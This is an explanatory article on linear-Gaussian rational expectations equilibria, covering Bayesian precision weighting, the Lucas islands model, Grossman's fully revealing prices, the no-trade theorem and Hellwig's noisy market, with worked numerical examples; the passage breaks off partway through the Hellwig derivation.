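# Linear-Gaussian Rational Expectations Equilibria: How Rational Agents Weigh Private Signals Against Prices and Other People's Actions

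## Estimating a hidden value from noisy signals

A linear-Gaussian rational expectations equilibrium is a solution to a family of economic models in which many people try to estimate the same unknown quantity, which might be the value of a company or next year's demand for wheat. Each person has different information and can learn something from what the others do. Someone who sees a share price jump can suspect that other traders have heard good news, so she can use the price as evidence alongside what she has found out herself. How much weight she should give the price depends on how other traders produced it, and they were weighing their own information against the same price. An equilibrium is a set of weights that is correct for each person when everyone uses it.

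In these models, "Gaussian" means that the unknown quantity and all the errors around it jointly follow a normal distribution, the bell curve. "Linear" means that every estimate, action and price is a weighted sum plus a constant.

Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that market prices pool knowledge that no single planner could gather. John Maynard Keynes had taken a more pessimistic view in 1936, when he likened professional investment to a newspaper contest in which entrants try to pick the faces that the other entrants will find prettiest. Vives (2011), in *Information and learning in markets*, asks whether the two views are compatible, and works mostly with models in which rational people's best actions are linear functions of what they know. Those models all rely on a general statistical calculation that combines several imperfect readings of one number.

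### Precision and the weighted average

The hidden state, θ, is the unknown quantity. A private signal, s = θ + ε, is a noisy reading of the hidden state that only one person sees, where the error ε is zero on average. The precision of a reading is one divided by the variance of its error, so an error variance of 4 gives a precision of 0.25, and an error variance of 1 gives a precision of 1.

Suppose Anna knows nothing about a value in advance and gets two readings with independent errors, 98 with error variance 4 and 104 with error variance 1. If she puts weight w on the 98 and 1 − w on the 104, the variance of her error is 4w² + (1 − w)². A plain average (w = 0.5) gives a variance of 1.25, which is worse than the variance of 1 from using the 104 alone. The variance is smallest when 8w = 2(1 − w), so w = 0.2. Her best estimate is 0.2 × 98 + 0.8 × 104 = 102.8, with an error variance of 0.8.

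The weights 0.2 and 0.8 are proportional to the precisions 0.25 and 1, and the precision of the combined estimate, 1/0.8 = 1.25, is the sum of those precisions. Both facts hold for any number of readings with independent errors, so even a poor reading, which gets a small weight, makes the combined estimate slightly more precise.

Usually people do know something in advance. The models express this as a prior belief: before any signal arrives, θ follows a normal distribution with mean θ̄ and precision τθ. LiCalzi (2011), in *Aggregation of Information and Rational Expectations*, gets the updated belief from Bayes' rule, which multiplies the prior probability of each possible θ by the probability of seeing s if that θ were true. For normal distributions both factors are exponentials of a squared distance, so the exponents add up to −½[τθ(θ − θ̄)² + τε(s − θ)²], where τε is the precision of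 the signal. As a function of θ this is one more quadratic, and so the updated belief is one more bell curve. It peaks at

E[θ | s] = (τθ·θ̄ + τε·s) / (τθ + τε)

and has precision τθ + τε. (Read E[θ | s] as "the expected value of θ given s".) The prior mean thus counts as one more reading. If Anna's 98 had been her prior mean, with the same variance of 4, she would still have arrived at 102.8. A shorter way to write the rule is E[θ | s] = (1 − ξ)θ̄ + ξs, with ξ = τε/(τθ + τε) as the weight on the signal.

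With n independent signals of equal precision, the same algebra gives their average a weight of nτε/(τθ + nτε). The average is a sufficient statistic, meaning that anyone who knows it can estimate the hidden value without the individual signals. The concept also matters when a price or an opinion summarizes many people's information.

### Why the best estimate is a straight line

Evidence need not arrive as a clean reading of θ. It can be a price, or somebody's remark about somebody else's guess. There is a formula that covers all of these, provided that θ and the observations are jointly normal, meaning that every weighted sum of them is itself normal. Collect the observations in a list y. Then

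E[θ | y] = θ̄ + Cov(θ, y)·Var(y)⁻¹·(y − E[y])

Var[θ | y] = Var(θ) − Cov(θ, y)·Var(y)⁻¹·Cov(y, θ)

Here Cov(θ, y) lists the covariances of θ with each observation, and Var(y) is the matrix of the observations' variances and covariances. The estimate is the prior mean plus the difference between the observations and their expected values, scaled by how closely the observations move with θ. With a single signal, Cov(θ, s) is 1/τθ and Var(s) is 1/τθ + 1/τε, and their ratio is the weight ξ from before. For a prior variance of 4 and a signal noise variance of 1, the weight is 4/5 and the remaining variance is 4 − 16/5 = 0.8.

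When the hidden value and the observations are jointly normal, the best estimate is a weighted sum of the observations, even if people can use nonlinear rules. Under any distribution, the error of the best linear estimate is uncorrelated with the observations. Pollock (1995), in *Minimum-Mean-Square-Error Prediction and Conditional Expectations*, explains that if the two were correlated, a forecaster could predict part of the error and improve the estimate. Under normality, the error is also independent of the observations, because it is itself a weighted sum of jointly normal variables, and jointly normal variables that are uncorrelated are independent. The course notes *Conditional expectation for Gaussians* (2025) base their proof on this step. The observations therefore contain no further information about the error, so no nonlinear rule can improve on the linear estimate.

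The same independence explains why the right-hand side of the second formula depends on y only through its variances and covariances. The error has the same spread whatever Anna observes, however surprising, so she can work out beforehand how uncertain she will be afterwards.

Most distributions do not behave like this. Suppose the value is either 90 or 110, with equal probability, and an agent sees a reading whose error is normal with variance 100. A reading of 100 leaves her as unsure as before, while a reading of 130 makes her almost certain that the value is 110. Her best estimate never exceeds 110, however high the reading is, so it cannot be a linear function of the reading. Pollock's weights would still give her the best linear estimate, because they use only means, variances and covariances, but a nonlinear rule would be more accurate.

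### Readings that share their errors

Precision weighting assumes that the signals' errors are independent. But people who read the same newspaper or watch the same price make some of the same mistakes, so a second opinion from the same source adds less information than an independent one would.

Frongillo, Schoenebeck and Tamuz (2011), in *Social Learning in a Changing World*, prove the general rule. Let C be the table in which row i, column j holds the covariance between the errors of reading i and reading j, with the variances on the diagonal. Let 1 stand for a column of ones. Among all weights that add up to one, the weights with the smallest error variance are

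1ᵀC⁻¹ / (1ᵀC⁻¹1)

The optimal weights are the column sums of C⁻¹, the inverse of the errors' covariance matrix, each divided by the total of those sums. The proof minimises the variance bᵀCb over weights b that sum to one. At the minimum, every entry of Cb is the same number, which means that every reading's error has the same covariance with the error of the combined estimate. If one reading's error covaried less than the others, moving a little weight onto that reading would lower the variance. When the errors are independent, C is diagonal and each reading's weight is its precision divided by the total precision. A prior can be included as one more row and column of C.

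The weights on Anna's two readings depend heavily on the correlation between their errors. With independent errors, the 98 gets weight 0.2. At a correlation of 0.25, its weight drops to 0.125, which moves the estimate from 102.8 to 103.25. At a correlation of 0.5, its weight is zero. In general, according to *Combination of measurements and the BLUE method* (2016), the poorer of two readings gets zero weight when the correlation equals the smaller standard deviation divided by the larger, here 1/2. Past that point its weight turns negative and the estimate falls outside the range of the readings (105.5 at a correlation of 0.75), though *Combining parameter values or p-values* (2017) cautions that such results are sensitive to the exact variances and correlations used.

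Shared errors also limit how accurate a crowd's average forecast can be. If 100 forecasters each have error variance 1 and their errors are independent, their average has error variance 0.01. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.25, the average has error variance 0.2575, about the same as the average of four independent forecasters.

### Other people's actions as signals

Suppose Anna has a prior with mean 100 and variance 4 and sees one private signal with noise variance 1, so her weight on the signal is 0.8. She announces an estimate of 103.2. Ben has the same prior, knows how she forms her estimate, and wants to learn from her.

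Anna's announcement of 103.2 is a weighted average of the prior mean and her signal s, 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × s. Ben can solve for her signal, s = (103.2 − 20)/0.8 = 104. An observer who treats 103.2 as a raw signal counts the prior twice, because Anna has already pulled her number towards 100. If he applies the usual weight of 0.8 to the announcement, he gets 100 + 0.8 × 3.2 = 102.56, which puts a total weight of 0.36 on the prior instead of the correct 0.2.

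If Ben also has his own signal, say 98 with variance 1 and an independent error, he can correctly combine it with Anna's information in two ways. He can recover Anna's signal from her estimate and combine it with the prior and his own signal, giving (0.25 × 100 + 104 + 98)/2.25 = 100.9. Or he can drop his prior, use her estimate of 103.2 with its full precision of 1.25, and combine that with his 98. Both methods give the same answer because her estimate is a sufficient statistic for everything she knew.

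Ben's inference worked because he knew that Anna gave her signal a weight of 0.8. Had he believed the weight was only 0.5, he would have concluded from the same 103.2 that she saw 106.4. Her weight matters even more if her announcement is noisy. Suppose Ben hears 20 + 0.8s plus random noise. After he divides by 0.8, he has her signal plus noise divided by 0.8. If her weight were 0.4, dividing by it would make the same noise twice as large, with four times the variance. The less a person responds to her signal, the less others can learn about it from a noisy announcement, and if she barely responds, they learn almost nothing.

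So far, only Ben has been watching Anna. If Anna also watches Ben, as traders in a market watch each other through the price, her best weights depend on how reliable his behaviour is as a signal. That depends on how strongly he responds to his private information, which depends on how much he thinks he can learn from her. Each person's best weights therefore depend on the other's. Vives describes how a rational trader puts less weight on her private information when the price becomes more informative, so less of that information gets into the price.

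Frongillo and colleagues model this loop explicitly, with a group tracking a value that drifts at random from one period to the next. Each period, every member gets a fresh reading, sees the previous estimates of the people around her, and recomputes her best weights. To do so she needs the covariances of the others' errors, which depend on the weights they used. The researchers make the strong assumption that everyone knows these covariances. They prove that if everyone sees everyone else's estimates, the group converges to a unique steady state from any starting point. With two people and every variance equal to one, each ends up putting a weight of about 0.586 on her fresh reading and 0.207 on each of the two previous estimates, her own included. A person working alone would put 0.618 on the fresh reading.

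### Rational expectations equilibrium

In a rational expectations equilibrium, people interpret prices or actions correctly, given how those prices or actions arise when everyone interprets them that way. The rule they use to interpret them is a fixed point, because when everyone responds according to that rule, the resulting prices or actions make the same rule correct.

LiCalzi gives a small example that does not use normal distributions. A buyer knows whether widgets have a high or a low value. She will pay 5 − q per widget for q widgets if the value is high, and 3 − q if it is low. The seller does not know the value and asks 1 + q, so the market clears at a price of 3 when the value is high and 2 when it is low. But the seller can then infer the value from the price. If she knew the value was high, she would ask 1 + 3q, and if she knew it was low, she would ask a flat 1. The price would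 then be 4 or 1. The prices 3 and 2 therefore hold only if the seller ignores what they reveal, while 4 and 1 hold even when she takes it into account. If she sees a price of 4, she infers a high value and asks 1 + 3q, and the market clears at 4.

Cespa and Vives (2008), in *Rational Expectations and Market Microstructure in Financial Markets*, define a rational expectations equilibrium in a financial market as one where every trader chooses the best trade given her signal and the price, total demand equals supply, and traders correctly conjecture how the price depends on θ and on the random orders u of noise traders, who buy and sell for reasons unrelated to θ.

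The term "rational expectations" goes back to Muth (1961), who proposed in *Rational Expectations and the Theory of Price Movements* that firms' expectations are essentially the predictions of the relevant economic theory. He assumed normal disturbances and linear equations, and solved for the unknown weights by equating coefficients.

That is still how economists find these equilibria. The method, known as guess and verify, has four steps:

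1. Guess that the price, or everyone's action, is a weighted sum of signals and noise plus a constant, and leave the weights as unknown letters.
2. Update beliefs. Under the guess, whatever people observe is jointly normal with θ, so the conditional-mean formula gives each person's estimate in terms of the unknown letters.
3. Let each person choose her best action given that estimate, and add the actions up to find the rule that the price or the actions really follow.
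4. Match coefficients: require each weight in the actual rule to equal the corresponding weight in the guess, and solve.

If the underlying variables are normally distributed and we guess a linear rule, everything stays normal, so the estimates are linear. With suitable preferences, the actions are then linear too, and the actual rule has the same form as the guess. This reduces a search over all possible rules to solving a few equations for a few unknown numbers. Cespa and Vives note that the initial guess can be about either the price or the traders' strategies.

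The textbook chapter *Aggregation of Information in Simple Market Mechanisms* gives an example in which a very large number of small firms sell the same product. The price is θ − b·x, where θ is the unknown strength of demand and x is average output, and a firm that produces xᵢ has costs of ½k·xᵢ². Each firm sees only its private signal s before choosing its output. If every firm produces a·s + c, the signal errors cancel out across so many firms, so average output is a·θ + c, and a firm with signal s expects a price of (1 − b·a)·E[θ | s] − b·c. The firm does best by producing until its marginal cost, k·xᵢ, equals that expected price. Since E[θ | s] puts weight ξ on the signal, the firm's output puts weight ξ(1 − b·a)/k on it. This weight must equal a, so a = ξ/(k + b·ξ). Matching the constant terms gives c.

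With ξ = 0.8, b = 1 and k = 2, a firm's best weight on its own signal is 0.4 if all the other firms ignore theirs. If the others all use 0.4, its best weight falls to 0.24, because a firm with good news can expect the others to have good news too, and their extra output will push the price down. A firm's best weight equals the weight the others use only at 0.8/2.8, or about 0.286.

Matching coefficients finds a linear equilibrium, but ruling out nonlinear ones takes a separate argument. In this example, such an argument shows that no other equilibrium exists among strategies with bounded means and variances. Matching coefficients also doesn't explain how firms would come to guess each other's weights correctly. They might try to reason their way to the equilibrium by assuming a weight for the others, working out the best response, and then assuming the others use that weight instead. Starting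 from zero, this gives 0.4, 0.24, 0.304 and 0.278, and the weights converge to the equilibrium value of 0.286. If costs are flatter, with k = 0.5, the equilibrium weight is 0.615, but the same reasoning gives 1.6, −0.96 and 3.14, moving further away each round. In this market, the firms' rationality and their common knowledge of the set-up (each knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on) are enough to lead them to the equilibrium if and only if b is smaller than k.

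LiCalzi raises the same worry about traders who must know a pricing rule before they can infer anything from a price. They might learn the rule from experience, but while learning they trade on wrong conjectures, and those trades change the prices they are learning from.

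## Prices as signals in the first models: Lucas and Grossman

### A baker who sees one price

In the early 1970s economists were trying to explain why a surprise increase in spending raises prices and, for a while, output. A producer should care only about the price of her product relative to other prices, so a rise in all prices should not change her output. Robert Lucas proposed in 1972 that producers mistake a rise in all prices for a rise in the relative price of their own product. *Some International Evidence on Output-Inflation Tradeoffs* (Lucas 1973) set out a simpler version and tested it. In this model, suppliers sell in many scattered markets and each sees only the current price in her own, so economists call it the islands model.

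Take a baker on one island. The hidden state θ is the general price level, measured in logarithms so that small differences are roughly percentages. She knows the economy's history, which gives her a prior with mean θ̄ and precision τθ. The price of bread on her island is s = θ + ε, where ε is a local shock with precision τε. This is the single-signal problem again, so her estimate of the general price level is (1 − ξ)θ̄ + ξs. In terms of the two variances, the weight on the local price is

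ξ = Var(θ) / (Var(θ) + Var(ε))

If general prices move a lot and local prices hardly move, ξ is close to one, and she attributes almost any surprise to inflation.

She bakes more when she thinks the relative price of bread has risen, so her output differs from its normal level by γ(s − E[θ | s]), where γ measures how strongly she responds to a relative price change she is sure of. (Lucas adds a term for the part of last year's deviation that persists.) Substituting her estimate of θ gives γ(1 − ξ)(s − θ̄).

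Suppose that γ = 1 and that local shocks have a standard deviation of 1%. If the general price level also has a standard deviation of 1% around its expected value, ξ is 0.5. When bread sells for 2% more than the baker expected, she attributes half of the increase to inflation and bakes 1% more. If the general price level instead has a standard deviation of 3%, ξ rises to 0.9, so she attributes 1.8 of the 2 points to inflation and bakes only 0.2% more.

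Local shocks cancel out across many islands, but the surprise in θ does not, because every supplier makes the same mistake about it. Total output therefore differs from normal by γ(1 − ξ)(θ − θ̄).

So far the variance of θ has been a given number. In the full model it depends on how suppliers respond, because Lucas takes total money spending as given and lets it divide between prices and output. Write g for γ(1 − ξ). If spending comes in v per cent above expectations, prices rise by v/(1 + g) and output by the rest. The variance of θ is then Var(v)/(1 + g)², which depends on g, while g depends on the variance of θ through ξ. Lucas solved this loop by guessing a linear price rule and matching coefficients, a method he credited to Muth. The share of a spending surprise that goes into output, φ, has to satisfy

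φ = γ·Var(ε) / [(1 − φ)²·Var(v) + (1 + γ)·Var(ε)]

In the baker's economy, if general prices have a standard deviation of 1%, spending has one of 1.5% and φ is 1/3. If general prices have a standard deviation of 3%, spending has one of 3.3% and φ is 1/11. Spending growth that everyone expects has no effect on output, because θ̄ already includes it. A government can therefore raise output only by surprising people, and the more erratic its policy is, the less each surprise raises output.

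### The test on eighteen countries

Lucas used annual data for 1951 to 1967 from the eighteen countries for which he had continuous series. Within each country he regressed output, measured as a deviation from its trend, on the growth of money spending and on the previous year's deviation. The coefficient on spending growth estimates φ. He then checked whether φ was lower in countries where spending growth varied more, assuming that γ and the local variance were roughly the same everywhere.

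In sixteen countries with fairly stable prices, the estimates of φ ranged from 0.287 to 0.910. In Argentina and Paraguay, where the variance of spending growth was more than ten times as large as in most of the others, they were 0.011 and 0.022. In the United States, an extra percentage point of spending growth was associated with 0.91% more output and 0.12 points more inflation in the same year, compared with 0.01% more output and 1.14 points more inflation in Argentina.

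This striking contrast rests on only two countries, and Lucas himself remarked that the sample amounted to only two "points". The predicted pattern is hard to see among the other sixteen. Canada, for example, had the most variable spending of the sixteen and the third-highest φ, at 0.759. The equations also fitted less well within countries than economists were used to with annual data, and the inflation equation fitted worse than the output equation.

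Ball, Mankiw and Romer (1988), in *The New Keynesian Economics and the Output-Inflation Trade-off*, accepted the cross-country pattern but rejected Lucas's explanation of it. In their account, firms change prices only occasionally because each change has a small cost. Firms reprice more often where demand is volatile, so a spending surprise passes quickly into prices and has little time to affect output. High average inflation also makes firms reprice more often. This distinguishes the theories, since in Lucas's model steady inflation of 20% a year is part of θ̄ and surprises nobody. Lucas's own data were not enough to distinguish them, because Argentina and Paraguay had by far the highest average inflation (22% and 16%) as well as the most volatile spending.

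Ball and colleagues found, across countries and over time, that higher average inflation goes with smaller effects on output, as sticky prices imply and Lucas's model does not. *Inflation dynamics and the output-inflation trade-off* describes later findings as mixed and inconclusive. Another weakness of Lucas's explanation is that governments publish price indices every month, so a baker doesn't have to infer the general price level from the price of bread for long.

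### Grossman's market

Lucas's baker learns from a price, but people on the other islands have no information that she would want to infer from it. In Sanford Grossman's 1976 model, several traders each hold a private signal about the value of the same asset, and each tries to infer the others' signals from the price. Qin and Hu (2006) restate the model in full in *On the Informational Role of Prices with Rational Expectations*.

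There are n traders and a fixed supply of X shares, each of which will pay θ. Cash earns no interest. Trader i sees sᵢ = θ + εᵢ, with independent errors of precision τε, and everyone shares the prior. Traders have constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), which means that the number of shares a trader wants does not depend on how rich she is. The coefficient ρ measures how much she dislikes risk. When her final wealth is normally distributed, maximising her expected utility comes to the same thing as maximising mean wealth minus ρ/2 times its variance. For x shares bought at price p, that is (E[θ | I] − p)x − ½ρ·Var[θ | I]·x², where I stands for her information. The best choice is

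x = (E[θ | I] − p) / (ρ·Var[θ | I])

She buys more when the expected profit per share is high, and less when she is uncertain or dislikes risk.

Start with traders who use only their own signals and learn nothing from the price. Anna sees 104 and Ben sees 98, each with error variance 1. Their prior has mean 100 and variance 4, ρ is 1, and there are two shares for sale. The market clears at a price of 100, where Anna wants four shares and Ben wants to sell two short. Demands are linear, and with equal precisions and equal ρ the price depends on the signals only through their average:

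p = (τθ·θ̄ + τε·s̄ − ρX/n) / (τθ + τε)

But anyone who knows this formula can use it to infer the average signal s̄ from the price. At a price of 100, Anna can work out that s̄ is 101, so Ben must have seen 98. She would then no longer want four shares, and the price would not stay at 100.

To find an equilibrium that survives this inference, guess that the price still depends on the signals only through s̄, and rises with it. Every trader can then recover s̄ from the price. Each trader's estimate then gives the average the usual weight for n signals, nτε/(τθ + nτε), and has precision τθ + nτε. Everybody has the same estimate and demands the same number of shares, which must be X/n for the market to clear. Putting that into the demand formula gives the price:

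p = E[θ | s̄] − ρX / [n(τθ + nτε)]

The price rises with s̄, so the guess is correct. The last term is a discount that pays traders for bearing risk. For Anna and Ben, the shared estimate is 100.89, the same estimate Ben reached in the previous section when he could recover Anna's signal exactly. The discount is 0.44, so the price is 100.44 and each holds one share.

Anna now gives her own signal no weight beyond the weight it already has in the price. Her signal differs from the average by s₁ − s̄ = ε₁ − ε̄, her error minus the average error. This difference does not contain θ, and it is uncorrelated with ε̄ because the covariance of ε₁ with ε̄ and the variance of ε̄ are both 1/(nτε). Since the variables are normal, the difference is independent of both θ and s̄, so it is pure noise once she knows the average. The price is therefore a sufficient statistic for everything the traders jointly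 know.

Her demand doesn't respond to the price either. With fixed beliefs, she would want (τθ + nτε)/ρ fewer shares if the price were one unit higher, which is the ordinary substitution effect. But the price always equals the shared estimate minus a constant, so she also infers from a price one unit higher that the share is worth one unit more, and this information effect makes her want exactly that many more shares. If both signals had been 104, the estimate would have been 103.56 and the price 103.11, and Anna would still have held one share. Qin and Hu note that traders end up with the same holdings as they would if nobody had any signals.

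### How the signals reach the price

A trader can influence the market only through her demand, and here every trader demands X/n shares whatever her signal. It is therefore unclear how the signals affect the price.

Cespa and Vives describe the natural trading procedure one might use to reach Grossman's price. Each trader submits a schedule stating how many shares she wants at every possible price, and an auctioneer picks the price at which total demand equals the supply. In Grossman's equilibrium, Anna and Ben would each ask for one share at every price. Total demand would then equal the supply of two at any price, so the auctioneer would have no reason to choose 100.44 over 103.11. Cespa and Vives conclude that no well-defined trading game produces this equilibrium.

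Diamond and Verrecchia (1981), in *Information Aggregation in a Noisy Rational Expectations Economy*, prove a more general result by swapping two traders' signals. They suppose that the price fully reveals the average and that signals affect the price only through traders' demands.

- If Anna sees 104 and Ben 98, the average is 101 and some price P clears the market.
- If Anna sees 98 and Ben 104, the average is the same, so P clears the market again.
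- If both see 104, Anna observes exactly what she observed in the first case when the price is P, so she demands the same as she did there. Ben observes what he did in the second case, and demands the same as he did there.

The shared estimate at P was the same in the first two cases, and so were the demands. Those demands still add up to the supply when both traders see 104, so P clears the market whether the average signal is 101 or 104. Traders therefore cannot tell from P which average is the true one.

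Grossman avoids this contradiction because his definition lets the price depend directly on all the signals, as if the auctioneer could see them. Diamond and Verrecchia rule this out, arguing that someone would then have to observe more than anyone in the market does.

Dubey, Geanakoplos and Shubik (1982), in *Revelation of Information in Strategic Market Games*, call the lack of an account of how scattered knowledge gets into prices "a grievous omission", since Hayek had wanted economists to answer that question. They also report Avraham Beja's finding that games in which traders submit whole demand functions have equilibria that are not rational expectations equilibria. In their own two-period alternative, traders act in the first period on their private information alone, the resulting prices reveal that information, and everyone uses it in the second period. With very many traders, prices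 still reveal everything in almost all such economies, but better-informed traders make money before that happens.

The timing changes other results too. Jackson and Peck (1997), in *Asymmetric Information in a Competitive Market Game*, point out that, read literally, the theory has traders see a price before taking the actions that produce it. In their game, traders bid money and offer shares without knowing the price, which is the total bid divided by the total offered. Some traders then pay for information in equilibrium, and prices can vary more than the payoffs they are supposed to reflect. A price can even exceed the highest possible payoff. When many people get good news at once, their combined bids push the price too high. They accept that risk because at other times few people get good news and the price is too low. Jackson and Peck don't claim that real exchanges work like this,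 but their example shows that rationality and a large number of traders are not enough to guarantee efficient prices.

### Why anyone would pay for a signal

Grossman himself saw the next problem, which arises when each signal has a small cost. If Ben buys a signal and the price reveals it, Anna can read it from the price, hold the same shares and save the cost. Ben reasons in the same way, so neither buys. But then the price contains no information, and a trader who bought the only signal could profit. With no signals, Anna and Ben's price would be 96, because the discount for risk is 4 when the variance is 4. A trader who bought the only signal and saw 104 would value the share at 103.2 and want nine shares at a price of 96. So there is no equilibrium, whether or not anyone buys a signal, and Grossman concluded that the market breaks down.

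Qin and Hu dispute half of this argument. They apply the fully revealing price to the lone buyer as well, so her signal gets into the price as soon as she has it. In the example, the price jumps from 96 to 102.4 and she still holds one share. On average, seeing the signal makes her worse off, because news that arrives before trading removes some of the risk, and with it some of the discount that rewards people for bearing risk. If Anna starts with only cash, trading is worth as much to her as a sure gain of 2 when nobody has a signal, 0.4 when one trader has one, and 0.22 when two do. Nobody would want a signal even if it were free, so an equilibrium does exist, in which everyone stays uninformed.

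The dispute is about whether a lone informed trader can buy at the old price. Qin and Hu's answer requires her signal to move the price even though her demand has not changed, and no trading game can reproduce that step. If she has to buy shares to move the price, she can profit as it moves, and Grossman's argument applies. On either view, nobody pays for information in a market with perfectly revealing prices.

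Grossman concluded that prices must be noisy enough for traders who collect information to hide it from others (quoted in Knowledge at Wharton). Later models of costly signals start from this conclusion.

### Traders who overlook their own influence

When Anna decides how much to buy, she treats the price as given. But the equilibrium price puts a weight of τε/(τθ + nτε) on her signal. With two traders this is 0.44, so the price would have been 0.44 higher if she had seen 105 instead of 104. She understands that other people's signals move the price, since this is how she learns from it, but she ignores that her own trading moves it too. Vives (2014), in *On the Possibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, calls this the "schizophrenia" problem, after Hellwig's 1980 paper.

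In this example, Anna's belief that she can buy as much as she likes at 100.44 is badly wrong. Ben wants to hold exactly one share whatever the price, so he would never sell her his share.

The mistake shrinks as the market grows. With 1,000 traders, the weight on her signal is about 0.001, and with a continuum of traders, each of whom is negligible, taking the price as given is fully rational. But the average signal then equals θ, so a fully revealing price would equal θ too. Cespa and Vives point out that traders would be indifferent about how many shares to hold at that price, because holding them would bring neither profit nor risk. A large market therefore removes the schizophrenia, but it doesn't explain how the signals got into the price.

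Ritzberger (2015), in *Order-Driven Markets are Almost Competitive*, defends price-taking in a different way, with an argument that works for any number of traders. He models an electronic order book in which traders submit limit orders, each naming a quantity and the worst acceptable price. A buyer faces other people's offers at a series of rising prices. At each price she can buy a little more without changing the price, so she behaves like a price-taker although she knows she could move it. She can also submit several orders at different prices to prepare for every situation she thinks possible, without seeing the price first. This result holds when each trader knows what the good is worth to her. In Grossman's market no trader knows this, and a trader may want more shares at a higher price because the higher price suggests that the shares are worth more. An order book that ranks orders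 by price cannot handle such demands, and Ritzberger finds that its equilibria then tend to be far from competitive.

In Vives's model, the asset's value to each trader has a part that all traders share and a part of her own, as when banks bid for central bank loans. A trader's signal tells her about both parts at once. The price reveals the shared part but not her own, so her demand still depends on her signal. This removes the difficulties without any noise, provided that the shared part does not dominate. The difficulties return if the asset is worth the same to everyone, as in Grossman's model.

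### The no-trade theorem

In Grossman's equilibrium, private information changes the price without changing anybody's holdings. Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, show that this absence of trade does not depend on his set-up or on normal distributions. In their theorem, risk-averse traders have already made every exchange that could benefit them all, for instance by sharing risks in an earlier round of trading, and then each receives private information. The traders may hold different priors about θ, but they must agree on how likely each signal is for any given value of θ. If it is common knowledge that a proposed trade is feasible and that everyone is willing to accept it, the trade must leave everyone's holdings unchanged.

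The proof works by contradiction. Suppose that in some circumstances it became common knowledge that everyone would accept a certain trade and that somebody would strictly gain. Before any signals arrived, the traders could have signed a contract to make this trade in exactly those circumstances and to do nothing otherwise. Each would have expected to gain or at least not to lose, which contradicts the assumption that they had already made every mutually beneficial exchange. The proof does not depend on how trade takes place, so it covers auctions and private bargaining as well as competitive markets.

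Common knowledge matters because a trader learns from the other side's willingness to trade. In an example by Milgrom and Stokey, Anna receives a dollar from Ben if θ = 1 and pays him a dollar if θ = 2. A clue x takes a value from 1 to 5. Out of 100 cases, the combinations of x and θ come up this often:

| | x = 1 | x = 2 | x = 3 | x = 4 | x = 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| θ = 1 | 20 | 5 | 5 | 15 | 5 |
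| θ = 2 | 5 | 15 | 5 | 5 | 20 |

Anna learns only which of the sets {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {5} contains x, and Ben learns only which of {1}, {2, 3} and {4, 5} does. Suppose x is 3. Anna knows it is 3 or 4, which makes θ = 1 twice as likely as θ = 2, so she likes the bet. Ben knows it is 2 or 3, which makes θ = 2 twice as likely as θ = 1, so he likes it too.

Now suppose each considers why the other is willing to bet. Anna will refuse if she learns that x is 5, since θ is then probably 2. So if Ben learns that x is 4 or 5 and Anna is willing to bet, x must be 4, which is bad for him, and he should refuse. When Anna knows that x is 3 or 4, Ben's willingness to bet therefore rules out 4. That leaves x = 3, where the odds are even, and the slightest aversion to risk makes her decline. Ben declines by the same reasoning, starting from the other end of the range of x.

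Milgrom and Stokey argue that under rational expectations, any attempt to trade on private news puts that news into the price. Even a small trader therefore cannot profit from private news by trading at almost unchanged prices, as earlier writers had thought possible.

They also show that when markets reopen after the signals arrive, there is always an equilibrium in which price changes reveal everything the traders jointly know. Traders deal in contracts that each pay out only for a particular value of θ, and each contract's price changes in proportion to how probable the observed signals are under that value. Traders can read these changes without knowing other people's tastes or holdings. Even in equilibria that reveal less, price changes "swamp" private signals, so a trader who has seen how prices moved can ignore her own signal, as in Grossman's model but without a linear rule.

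The theorem makes it harder to explain how information reaches prices. Milgrom and Stokey end by asking how it can do so if informed traders neither trade nor use their signals, and they say that only a model of price formation can answer the question. Uneasy Money's *More on Arrow’s Explanatory Gap and the Milgrom-Stokey Argument* (2021) objects that rational expectations makes such a model redundant by already assuming that every trader can calculate the equilibrium price. The objection is fair against Grossman's equilibrium but weaker against models like that of Dubey and colleagues, where traders have to act before the price exists.

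People also trade for reasons other than information, such as taxes or a need for cash. Diamond and Verrecchia give each trader a random initial holding of shares that only she knows, so a high price can reflect either good news or a shortage of shares. This kind of noise is the usual way to avoid the difficulties of full revelation, because it gives traders a reason to use their own signals.

Diamond and Verrecchia also cite evidence that actual share prices do not reflect everything traders jointly know. At the end of each month, each price that goes into the consumer price index is known to somebody, so traders jointly know the index before the government announces it. If share prices already reflected all of this knowledge, the announcement would not move them. William Schwert found in 1981 that the announcement measurably moved share prices.

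## The noisy market price: deriving the equilibrium weights

Martin Hellwig's 1980 paper, *The Aggregation of Information in Competitive Markets*, kept Grossman's traders and added random orders to the market. A high price can then reflect good news or noise traders' buying, and nobody can tell which. Each trader's own signal therefore remains useful, and her trades move its information into the price. According to *Information Aggregation in a Financial Market with General Signal Structure* (Lou, Parsa and colleagues, 2019), Hellwig studied a market with a finite number of traders, then a large economy, the limit as the number of traders grows. The large economy is easier to solve and removes the "schizophrenia" problem of Grossman's market.

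### Guessing the demands and clearing the market

A very large number of traders can buy or sell short an asset that will pay θ. They share a prior with mean θ̄ and precision τθ, and the same CARA coefficient ρ. Each sees her own signal s = θ + ε, with an independent error of precision τε. Noise traders buy u shares for every informed trader in the market, where u is normal with mean zero and precision τu, and independent of everything else. If u is negative, they sell. There are no other shares, so the informed traders' holdings must average −u. (A known, fixed supply, as in Grossman's market, would only lower the price by a constant.)

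Cespa and Vives solve this market by guessing the traders' strategies. Each trader submits a demand schedule, and the guess is that all schedules have the form

x = a·s − c·p + k

with the numbers a, c and k still unknown. The signal errors cancel out across so many traders, so the average signal is θ, and the market clears when a·θ − c·p + k + u = 0. Rearranging this gives

ẑ = (c·p − k)/a = θ + u/a

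Anyone who knows the schedules can calculate the middle expression from the price. It equals the hidden value plus noise, so it gives every trader another reading of θ. This reading, which Cespa and Vives call ẑ, has error u/a and precision a²τu. When traders respond strongly to their signals, a is large and the noise traders' orders distort the reading less. A small a magnifies the noise, just as dividing by a small weight did with Anna's noisy announcement.

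### Updating and matching

In a large market, a trader's own error has no effect on the price, so the errors in s and ẑ are independent and she can weight them by their precisions. Let T be the total precision, τθ + τε + a²τu. Her estimate is then

E[θ | s, p] = (τθ·θ̄ + τε·s + a²τu·ẑ) / T

The prior mean, her own signal and the reading from the price get the weights τθ/T, τε/T and a²τu/T. Her demand is the expected profit per share divided by ρ times the remaining variance, which is 1/T:

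x = T·(E[θ | s, p] − p)/ρ = (τθ·θ̄ + τε·s + a²τu·ẑ − T·p)/ρ

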